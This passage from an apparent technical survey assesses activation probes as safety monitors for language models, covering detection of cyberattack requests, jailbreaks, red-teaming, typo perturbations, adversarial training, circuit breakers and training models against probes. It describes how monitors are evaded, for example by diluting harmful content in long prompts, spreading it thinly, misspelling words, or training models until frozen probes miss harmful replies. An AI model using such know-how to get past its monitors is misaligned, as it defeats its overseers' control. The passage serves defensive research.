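| Moving average | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Maximum | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Rolling window | 8.0 | 8.0 | −0.1 |

Mean pooling dilutes the harmful passage even in the short prompt. Attention pooling works with 100 tokens but fails with a million, because the weights of the ordinary tokens add up. Maximum pooling instead raises false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. The rolling window gets all three cases right because it needs at least two high-scoring tokens close together, but an attacker could try to evade it by spreading the harmful content thinly.

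### Nine test sets for a cyberattack probe

Kramár and colleagues trained these probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training set of 3,175 prompts contained only 41 multi-turn attacks and no long prompts. For each design, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data.

They then measured false positives on four test sets and misses on five, all of which differed from the training data. The long prompts contain whole code repositories, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request comes before the code, after it or just before the last repository. For the known jailbreaks, they applied published tricks, such as adding a fixed suffix, to the short attacks. For the automated red-teaming set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a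 natural part of a story. An automated judge checked whether each rewrite kept the harmful intent by comparing the reply it produced with the reply that a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request.

The table gives the error rates, in percent, of four probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash when it reads and judges the prompt. Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe for further experiments.

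| Test set | Mean, linear | Moving average, linear | Attention | Rolling window (selected) | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives: ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False positives: short security questions | 11.4 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| False positives: long coding prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| False positives: multi-turn security talk | 8.2 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
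| Misses: short attacks | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Misses: long attacks | 99.1 | 1.7 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Misses: multi-turn attacks | 63.3 | 5.4 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Misses: known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Misses: automated red-teaming | 47.6 | 14.2 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Reported weighted error | 6.18 | 8.63 | 3.53 | 2.64 | 2.04 |

The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of the long attacks and 70% of the known jailbreaks. Dilution explains most of these misses, because the moving-average probe, whose linear weights were trained in the same way, missed only 2% and 3%. But the moving-average probe flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security, which makes it useless in practice. According to the study's text, attention pooling raises too many false alarms on long prompts, but the table shows no false alarms and 88% of attacks missed,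 as in the million-token example.

The rolling-window probe fixed the problem with long prompts without any long training data. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources.

Neither approach much improved detection of the automated red-teaming prompts. The selected probe missed 42% of them, almost the same share as the ordinary attention probe. These prompts came from a single rewriting step rather than a search against each probe, so a determined attacker should do better. Kramár and colleagues also gave the attacker ten rounds of feedback on whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful reply, but this worked no better than ten independent first attempts. These results fit their statement that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

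Two of the test sets seem to be small. Nearly all the reported miss rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that the set had 231 prompts and the selected probe missed seven. The rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are multiples of 1/61, suggesting 61 conversations. The results may also understate how well linear probes can perform. On 12 unrelated datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute the gap to a training setup they had tuned for much larger probes.

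### Setting the threshold

To choose thresholds and rank classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates eᵢ into a weighted average:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ·eᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses and 2 for false positives on harmless prompts about security. Attacks are rare, so a service can tolerate some misses and some false positives among security researchers, but very few false positives among everyone else. The validation prompts came from different sources than the test prompts, which guards against a threshold that only works on one kind of traffic. For instance, none of the ordinary validation prompts were about coding, while all the ordinary test prompts were.

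The published totals don't match these weights. For the selected probe, the nine rates give a total of 4.2%, not the published 2.64%. Weighting misses by 2 instead of 5 reproduces all five published totals to within rounding. With the stated weights, the totals from left to right would be about 12.3%, 8.5%, 7.3%, 4.2% and 3.1%, which puts the moving-average probe ahead of the mean-pooled one. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error either way, although the study's text says a variant of the rolling-window probe outperforms every language model tested.

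The weight given to misses when choosing a classifier strongly affects how many attacks get past it. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the classifiers missed too many attacks. The design selected with the higher weight flagged more ordinary short prompts (0.7%, up from 0.2%), but it missed fewer red-teaming prompts (42%, down from 70%) and fewer long attacks (3%, down from 10%).

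A probe's random starting point matters less than its design. Keeping the best of 100 probes on validation data, rather than the middle one, lowered the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while the gap between the best and simplest designs was about 4 points. Kramár and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. It generated about 2,500 probe designs, including one that was essentially MultiMax with weights on the heads, and its final design did about as well as the rolling-window probe.

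### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A probe and a language model make different mistakes, so a cascade that combines them can do better than either alone. Kramár and colleagues' cascade lets a prompt through if the probe's score is at most t₁ and flags it if the score is at least t₂. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the prompts whose scores fall in between.

The search for good thresholds starts with the language model judging every prompt. It then moves the prompts with the lowest and highest scores to the probe, at each step choosing the end that adds the least error per language model call saved. Moving a prompt can reduce the error, since the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. The best cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The study gives two figures for the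 share of prompts that the probe passes on to the language model, 8% and about 3%.

A builder could also switch at random between two pairs of thresholds to meet an exact budget. Kramár and colleagues advise against this for a security system, because an attacker can resend the same prompt until the random choice lets it through. The lowest-error cascade never needs this randomness.

To get past the cascade, an attack has to lower the probe's score to t₁ instead of the single threshold t. With a linear probe, the smallest successful step is longer by (t − t₁)/‖w‖. A prompt that scores below t₁ never reaches the language model, however obvious its intent. Flash alone missed 21% of the red-teaming prompts, half as many as the probe. How much of that difference a cascade recovers depends on how many of these prompts score between t₁ and t₂.

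### How many labels to collect

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) give formulas that predict a probe's accuracy from the model's size and the number of labelled examples. They trained two types of probe on 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 32 to a million labels. One was a linear probe on the last token at one layer, and the other was Cunningham and colleagues' all-layer probe.

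They had to build their own data because a probe trained on 32 labeled examples was close to perfect on several public safety datasets, where the words alone were enough to predict the label. Their six datasets consist of pairs that differ only in the part that decides the label. For example, one harmful request asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and its harmless counterpart asks the same about stage money.

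The laws describe the probe error E = 1 − AUROC. With plenty of labels, the error falls to a floor that depends on the number of parameters N, in billions:

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

With D labels, the error lies between this floor and 0.5, the value for random scoring:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D·√N)

For all-layer probes on Qwen2.5 models that judge whether a factual statement is true, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400. Doubling the size of the model therefore lowers the floor by about 14%. Take Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, and 10,000 labels:

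1. The floor is 0.15 × 7.6^(−0.22), or about 0.096.
2. The fraction of the distance that remains is 3,400 / (3,400 + 10,000 × 2.76), or about 0.11.
3. The predicted error is 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.11, or about 0.14, which is an AUROC of 0.86.

Wu and Wei use the same laws to compare the resources that models of different sizes need. Laws fitted only on models up to 7B predict that reducing this error to 0.13 would take 14,900 labels with the 7B model and 7,230 with the 14B model. They measure resources as the number of parameters, in billions, multiplied by the number of labels. The larger model needs less by this measure, at 107,000 against 113,000. Their measurements agreed, but a 5% difference is too small to be strong evidence. In a wider test, they kept only cases where one option needed at least twice the resources of the other, and the laws correctly predicted which needed less in 73% of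 45 such cases.

The laws fitted to a family's smaller models predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. These predictions are useful for planning, though 0.02 is a third of the error when the error floor is about 0.06. The constants also vary between model families and tasks, so a builder has to refit them for each.

The laws can also help choose between designs. For Qwen2.5-32B on true and false statements, they predicted that the last-token probe would be better below 9,300 labels and the all-layer probe better above that; the measured crossover was at 9,100. The formula for the last-token probe needs one more constant, which makes the error fall more gradually as labels are added.

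These results come from fixed test sets of 36,000 examples each. One of the tasks wraps requests in 257 public jailbreak templates and four encodings, but none of these adapts to the probe. The laws therefore predict how well a probe will rank more examples of the same kind, but not how well it will withstand an attacker. More labels may still be useful after the error curve flattens, because in the Gaussian example of robust learning the margin kept growing long after ordinary accuracy had levelled off. A builder with a few thousand labels who follows the laws may also end up with a last-token probe, the design most exposed to typing errors near the end of a prompt.

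### Typing errors

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how typing errors affect the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and the probes that read them. Changing one letter to its neighbour on the keyboard rotated the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, without changing its length much. The effect fell below 15% of its original size after about ten more tokens. Two other models showed the same pattern.

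Turning an activation by 45 degrees moves it much farther than most margins. In the worked example with 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation moves by about 49, while the boundary is only 2 away. But a random step of that length would change the score by only about 0.8, so the probe's label can stay the same if the typo mostly moves the activation in directions that barely affect the score.

David and colleagues trained probes on 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets to separate malicious requests and prompt injections from harmless requests. They then added an average of 3.3 small errors to each test prompt, mostly near the end, such as a mistyped last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. At a false positive rate of 1%, the recall of a linear probe on the last token fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a builder who checked only AUROC would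 hardly have noticed the problem. A non-linear probe on the same token lost 12.5 points of recall, so the extra capacity did not help.

Probes that read more of the prompt did much better when the errors were close together. The picture changed when David and colleagues put a typing error in every second word:

| Probe | Recall lost, errors near the end | Recall lost, errors in every second word |
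|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, mean of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A plain average can tolerate a few disturbed tokens but not hundreds, whereas attention and maximum pooling can still use the tokens that remain informative.

Heavy typing errors can also help an attacker get the model to comply with a malicious prompt. David and colleagues had a language model compare 294 pairs of replies to clean and misspelt malicious prompts. In 15 pairs, the errors moved the reply from refusal towards compliance, mostly when every second word was misspelt.

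Training a last-token probe on prompts with random typing errors reduced the loss from 12.0 to 3.7 points, but reading the activation further from the error worked better. David and colleagues append a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the activation at its end, and then remove the text from the model's memory so that it can't affect the reply. With this method, recall was 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on misspelt ones. Processing the extra text took less than 4 milliseconds for a single prompt and up to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

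Changing the dataset hurt the probes' performance far more than any typing error did. David and colleagues retrained the probes 29 times, leaving out one dataset each time and testing on it. Accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 82%, depending on the probe design. On the seven left-out datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, the linear last-token probe caught an average of only 39% of malicious prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 47% with the appended text. On one set of harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools, every design flagged more than 97% of the prompts. Randomly splitting one pool of data would not reveal these failures, so a builder should hold out at least one whole source for testing.

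### Number formats and batch sizes

The activations for the same text can vary slightly between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of prompts processed together (the batch size). *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained each probe on activations from one number format and batch size, then tested it on activations from others.

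At the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, and no probe's accuracy moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. Such small effects are expected when activations move in random directions. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with coarse rounding, changing the batch size typically moved an activation by about 1% of its length. In the worked example, that is a step of 0.64, which changes the score by about 0.01 in a random direction but by 0.64 in the worst direction, so stability under rounding is not evidence of robustness to attack.

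Probes that read the model's reply were less stable, because rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs. With bfloat16, changing the batch size had changed the tokens in 25% of replies by the twentieth token. Across all the comparisons, 2.8% of verdicts at that token changed. The rate was 12.9% where the texts had diverged and 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched. Accuracy changed by only 0.3 points because verdict changes in the two directions mostly cancelled out, so a builder should count the individual verdicts that change. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied, none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

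Khatri's probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, which are easier tasks than most safety monitoring. A probe with a strict threshold on harder data has more inputs close to its boundary, and Khatri expects such a probe to be more sensitive.

### Changes of style

Kumar's deception probes also had nearly perfect test scores but did much worse when the models answered in different styles. To collect training data, Kumar asked Gemma 3 models factual questions, using a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to tell them either to answer honestly or to lie. Kumar then asked for answers in eight styles, including pirate, child, robot and poet, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. The average AUROC fell to 0.65 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.76 for 4 billion, 0.61 for 12 billion and 0.49 for 27 billion. The largest model's probe was no better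 than chance in any style.

Kumar attributes this to narrow training data and reports that adding four of the styles to the training set restores nearly perfect detection in the other four. The probes trained with added styles did score well, but those trained without them also did much better in this second experiment than in the first:

| Model | First experiment, plain training | Second experiment, plain training | Second experiment, four styles added |
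|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27 billion parameters | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

These are average AUROCs on the four styles missing from the training data. For the 27-billion-parameter model, most of the recovery came before any styles were added. Kumar attributes this to using layer 34 instead of layer 27, but doesn't explain the smaller jump in the 4-billion-parameter model. Adding the styles raised the average by about 0.06 in both models. If the layer is the reason, one layer can be useless and another fairly good once the style changes, even when both look equally good on clean data.

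The labels were also unreliable, because in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probes for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models separated these answers from honest ones as well as they separated real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. They had apparently learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, or its side effects, rather than a false answer. Probes trained on one kind of deception also transferred badly to others. In the largest model, a probe trained on these factual lies had an AUROC of 0.15 on answers that contradicted the model's own estimated beliefs. This is far below chance and means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

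## Train the classifier or the model against attacks

David and colleagues' last-token probe lost less recall to typing errors when its training data included such errors. Those errors were random, unlike an attacker's changes. Adversarial training instead uses the changes that hurt the current classifier most. A builder can apply it to the probe alone, leaving the language model's activations as they are, or retrain the language model so that attacks have less effect on the activations the probe reads.

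### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small over labelled examples (x, y). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each example's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations that the classifier should withstand, such as all changes with an l2 length of at most e. One training step works as follows:

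1. Draw a batch of labelled examples and move each one to a random point within the limit.
2. Search for a worse perturbation with projected gradient descent, the same repeated small steps that Stevinson and colleagues used. For CIFAR-10 photographs, Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of 2 colour levels each, with a limit of 8 levels out of 255.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples.

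The update treats the perturbations as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem shows that the update still lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition usually holds for neural networks, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the loss on perturbed examples fell steadily. They also ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The final losses for each image were close together, which suggests that a gradient search rarely misses a much worse perturbation.

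The attack used in training has to be strong. Networks trained on large single-step perturbations learned to recognise those perturbations and had no resistance to the repeated search. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a similar result for text. It trained classifiers built on Pythia models against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose tokens to insert, and measured the computation needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10%. When training used random tokens instead, no model of any size reached 10%.

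The classifier also needs enough capacity. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks were accurate after ordinary training but assigned every image to the same class when trained against the repeated search. Separating the regions around the training points may require a boundary that bends much more than one that separates only the points.

### What the maximum does to a linear probe

For a linear probe, the maximum has an exact solution. Let y be +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless activations, and let s = w·h + b be the score, with the threshold at 0. Logistic regression minimises the average of

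log(1 + e^(−y·s))

This loss rises as y·s falls. As calculated earlier, a step of length e lowers it by at most e·‖w‖, when the step points straight against the correct label, so the worst-case loss is

log(1 + e^(−(y·s − e·‖w‖)))

Adversarial training of a linear probe therefore subtracts e·‖w‖ from every correctly signed score. Dividing the score by ‖w‖ gives the margin as a distance, which shrinks by e. The builder can add this term directly to the loss without searching for attacks. If the limit on the perturbation applies to each entry separately, the subtracted term is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

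How much this helps depends on the data. The table compares three linear classifiers on the earlier two-direction example, where the gap between the classes is wide along A and narrow along B. The attacker can take a step of length 1.

| Linear classifier | Weight on B divided by weight on A | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate without attack | 10 | 99.8% | 0.001% |
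| Difference of class means | 0.1 | 97.8% | 84.5% |
| Most accurate under attack | 0.2 | 97.9% | 84.6% |

Adversarial training lowers the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs by about two points, but it keeps the classifier from failing almost completely under attack. A classifier that uses the difference of class means does nearly as well without adversarial training.

When the noise is equal in all directions, as in the example with 4,096 dimensions and class means at ±2, adversarial training can move the threshold but doesn't change the best direction. Suppose the builder perturbs only the harmful examples, since nobody gains from causing false alarms, and again allows steps of length 1. If both kinds of error count equally, the best threshold moves from 0 to −0.5. Recall under attack rises from 84% to 93%, and the false positive rate rises from 2.3% to 6.7%. The builder could get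 the same result without adversarial training by lowering the threshold directly.

In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2025) analyse linear classifiers when the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in proportion. They find that some directions can be defended without loss of accuracy, and that protecting all directions uniformly works well. The e·‖w‖ term gives this kind of protection.

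Training examples can make a probe look much more robust than it is. Suppose the builder has 200 labelled activations from the 4,096-dimensional example, reverses the signs of the harmless ones, and uses the average as w. On average, those 200 activations lie 4.9 from the boundary on the correct side, but new ones lie only 0.8 from it. A step of length 2 would make the probe misclassify almost none of the training examples, so training on such steps would correct little. After the same step, the probe would classify only 12% of new activations correctly. The builder should therefore choose e using held-out activations.

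A non-linear probe does need the repeated search. The search still takes little compute if the builder has stored the activations, because each step runs only the probe, not the language model.

### Results and costs on images

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image networks with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of four attacks. The late-2020 figures below come from RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. They are for CIFAR-10 images, with attacks allowed to change each colour value by up to 8/255.

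| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best network in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |

Progress since then has been slower. In April 2026, the highest accuracy under attack in CodeSOTA's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, a third-party listing, was 71.07%. Its newest entries are from 2023, so the record may be higher. *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies networks after adversarial training, reports a network with 93.63% ordinary accuracy and 78.21% accuracy under a 50-step gradient search. AutoAttack, a harder test, would probably give a lower figure. So even the best networks misclassify more than a fifth of images after a change that people barely notice.

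The best network of 2020 was very large and had extra training data. Small networks lose more accuracy when they are made robust. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods on a small network, where one method reaches 81.11% accuracy without attack and 50.09% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same method reaches 54.10% and 25.16%.

Training also takes ten times as long with a ten-step search, according to Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues. For the text classifiers in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, the training needed to reach the 10% target grew more slowly than model size, with exponents of 0.60 for spam detection, 0.35 for film reviews and 0.40 for password matching. With an exponent of 0.60, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much training. The film review exponent is uncertain, and the wider of its two reported intervals includes zero.

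Adversarial training gives weak protection against perturbations unlike those in the training set. The survey *Auto-ART* (2026) describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

A probe faces the same difficulty, because rewording a prompt can move an activation much further than any short step used in training. The builder can define S as a set of rewordings of each harmful request, rather than a ball around the activation, and train on whichever rewording the probe currently scores lowest. This matches what a text attacker can do, but it protects only against the kinds of rewording the builder thought to generate.

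### On and off the data manifold

One explanation for why adversarial training works is that ordinary training leaves a classifier's behaviour largely undetermined away from the data manifold, the low-dimensional surface near which data lie. An attacker can exploit this by moving an input off the manifold. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) argues that the change needed can become arbitrarily small, in l∞ size, as the gap grows between the number of entries in a vector and the number of directions in which data vary. On this account, adversarial training amounts to ordinary training on data that also vary in the remaining directions, which may also explain why it needs more examples.

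This can happen with a linear probe. Suppose activations vary in only 100 of 4,096 directions, and the probe's starting weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.02. Training on unperturbed activations can't change the weights in the other 3,996 directions, apart from a fixed offset that the constant b can absorb. Those leftover weights have a length of about 1.26. If the useful part of w has length 1, they reduce the distance from a harmful activation with a score of 2 to the boundary from 2 to 1.24. Training with the e·‖w‖ term removes the leftover weights, because they raise the worst-case loss without improving any prediction. Starting the weights at zero or penalising large weights also fixes the problem.

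*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that image perturbations that stayed approximately on the data manifold succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. This matters for probes because an attacker who can only send text is limited to activations that the model can produce from text.

Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025) use the distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold examples to explain a difference between kinds of network in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*. They argue that training on off-manifold examples improves robustness, while on-manifold examples help ordinary accuracy. They measure how far a perturbed activation is off the manifold by projecting it onto the directions in which ordinary activations vary most and recording the remainder. They also estimate each layer's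 intrinsic dimension and divide it by the layer's width.

In image networks and in text-generating models such as Llama 2, this ratio is lowest in the early layers. In BERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole text at once and are often used as classifiers, it is lowest in the last layer. Altinisik and colleagues therefore perturb BERT's last layer. They freeze everything below it and train only the classifier on top, which makes the method almost identical to adversarial training of a probe. The results come from an earlier version of the study, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (2024). Accuracy under attack is averaged over three attack methods that substitute words.

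| Task for BERT | No attack: ordinary training | No attack: last layer perturbed | Under attack: ordinary training | Under attack: first layer perturbed | Under attack: last layer perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 94.5% | 94.6% | 34.2% | 47.1% | 73.5% |
| Film reviews | 92.2% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 32.6% | 67.4% |
| Business reviews | 97.0% | 97.0% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 75.9% |

These gains are large for a change to the final classifier alone, and ordinary accuracy did not fall. They suggest that training on small steps in activation space can help against attackers who can change only words. But word-substitution attacks use the classifier's confidence to choose words, so a classifier may withstand them because its confidence has become less informative, even if its margins haven't grown.

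Altinisik and colleagues also tested filters that detect harmful prompts, using prompts with misleading endings found by a GCG search. Training against attacks raised the BERT filter's detection rate from 0% to 100% on one dataset, but only from 26.4% to 51.6% on another. On that second dataset, a RoBERTa filter improved from 0.3% to 96.8%.

The 2024 version puts the method's GPU time at 25–33% of that of standard adversarial training, but the 2025 abstract reports a reduction of only 25–33%. The 2024 version also describes the method as three times faster, which fits the first figure.

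Most activation probes monitor models that generate text, and in those models the ratio is lowest near the input. Under Altinisik and colleagues' rule, the layer to perturb is then the first rather than the last, which means ordinary adversarial training of the whole network. A probe on a late layer may therefore gain less than the BERT classifiers did, though the study didn't test such a probe.

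### Changing the model's activations

Hardening a probe cannot add information to the activations it reads. If harmful and harmless activations overlap, or lie close together in every direction that distinguishes them, the builder has to change the language model. Two methods from 2024 do this by training on the model's internal activations.

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations at one or more layers inside the model. The training searches for a small displacement that makes the model produce a bad reply, then updates the model to behave well despite it:

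min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(rest of the model applied to h + δ, desired reply) ]

The method doesn't require the builder to predict which prompts would cause such a displacement, so it can cover attacks that nobody has thought of. But it also trains on some activations that no text can produce. Because the training aims to improve the model's reply, it doesn't necessarily move harmful activations further from a probe's boundary.

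**Representation rerouting**, also known as circuit breakers, trains the model so that its activations on harmful examples point at right angles to those of the original model. A second loss term keeps activations on harmless examples where they were. Turning an activation of length 64 by 90 degrees moves it about 91, far more than the margin of 2 in the worked example. A probe trained on the original model may no longer work, but one trained after rerouting could have much larger margins. This benefit is limited to inputs whose activations move, so an attacker will look for harmful prompts that the rerouting missed.

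Later tests found that both kinds of defence can fail. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that attacks optimised against defences that use internal activations have got past them, so good results against a fixed list of attacks don't show that a defence is secure. It also notes that rerouting can make a model respond to harmful requests with disrupted text instead of a clear refusal.

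### Matching activations across rewordings

Activation consistency training does almost the opposite of rerouting. It trains the model to produce the same activations for a disguised harmful request as for the plain version, which the model already recognises as harmful. Irpan and colleagues introduced the method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). In their tests, it was less effective against jailbreaks than training the model to give the same reply to both versions, but it barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

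Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested both approaches on five models that write out their reasoning before answering. For each pair of prompts, the loss is

Σ over layers ℓ and shared tokens t of ‖h_new(disguised)[ℓ, t] − h_old(plain)[ℓ, t]‖²

Here h_old is an activation of the original model, which the trainer computes once and stores. A plain request and its disguised version may share no words, so the loss uses only the identical tokens at the end of both. These are usually about six formatting tokens that end the user's message and open the model's reply. A similar loss on harmless prompts keeps the model's ordinary behaviour from drifting.

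For a probe that reads one of these tokens, the loss limits how much disguising a request can change the score. If the two activations are a distance r apart, the scores differ by at most r·‖w‖. Training lowers r on the pairs it uses, about 100 per model for jailbreaks, but doesn't guarantee that r will be small for new disguises. Training on replies may instead let disguises change the score more, since Shah and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it moves the two sets of activations further apart.

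The experiments measured whether the models resisted attacks, not whether a probe detected the attacks. Activation training brought the success rate of fixed jailbreaks to 4% or less on four of the five models. Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. Such attackers succeeded almost every time against undefended models, but almost never against three of the models with activation training. Training on replies protected models much less reliably.

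The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks was clearest for prompt injection, in which a document contains text meant to give the model new instructions. On GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time after training on replies and 29.6% after training on activations. The order reversed for adaptive attacks on another benchmark, which succeeded 57.4% of the time after training on replies and 37.0% after training on activations. Neither method withstood the adaptive prompt injections on Gemma 4 E4B. On Phi-4-reasoning, training on replies did better but reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks.

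Much of the new resistance to jailbreaks also seems to depend on one direction in activation space. Adding a vector in that direction to the original model's activations made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting the vector from the trained model's activations made that model comply again. An attacker who can modify the activations could therefore undo much of the defence by subtracting the vector.

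### Training the model against its own probe

A builder could also train the model on the probe's score, penalising the model whenever its activations look harmful. But the model could learn to produce activations that the probe doesn't flag, without changing its behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares frozen probes, which stay the same throughout training, with probes that are updated each time the model changes.

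The harmfulness experiments used two models that readily answer harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. The probes learned from 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies. During training, the model writes its own replies, and each of the K probes contributes a penalty for every token:

penalty = max(0, 1 + z_k)

The score z_k is positive when probe k detects harm, and the penalty is zero once z_k is at or below −1. A second term keeps the model's behaviour on harmless requests close to the original. The main experiments used either one linear probe or 16 probes that read a non-linear transformation of the activation. With 16 probes, a token counted as harmful if any of them detected harm.

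With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero but the replies stayed harmful, scoring above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1. In the worked example, the model can do this by moving a typical harmful activation by less than 5% of its length.

Harmfulness fell substantially when the probes were updated along with the model. After each change to the model, the probes train for a few steps on its current activations for the same 1,500 labelled replies, so they follow the harmful direction as it moves. A similar experiment on honesty used MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probes.

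The researchers then trained fresh linear probes from scratch on the finished models. The table gives their AUROC on held-out examples.

| Model tested by the fresh probe | Harm, Mistral 7B | Harm, Llama 3 8B | Dishonesty, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against one updated linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training against 16 updated non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

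The property therefore remained almost as easy to read as before. After models were trained against frozen probes, new probes could still detect harmfulness, so those models had evaded the frozen probes' particular boundaries without erasing the information. The researchers see this as evidence against banning all training on the output of interpretability tools.

The table compares fresh probes with earlier ones and doesn't show that either would make a good monitor. If both classes' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would catch only about 10% of harmful replies at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The held-out examples also came from the same source as the training examples.

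The lower harmfulness scores came partly from bad replies. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often changed the subject or wrote disrupted text, and one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Replies stayed coherent after the honesty training.

A builder who trains a model this way should not use the training probe as the deployed monitor, even if training kept updating it, because the model has learned to score well on it. A new probe that played no part in the training, with labels from a different source, is safer. The builder also needs to measure the margins again, because the new probe reads activations from a changed model.

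## Prove a bound on the attack a classifier withstands

A classifier that withstands every attack its builder tries may still fail against an untested one. A certificate proves that no change within a limited set can alter the classifier's output. This set is usually a ball around the input, and its radius is called the certified radius. The proof doesn't cover changes outside the set, so a certificate is useful only if the set contains the changes an attacker can make.

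### Linear probes and Lipschitz bounds

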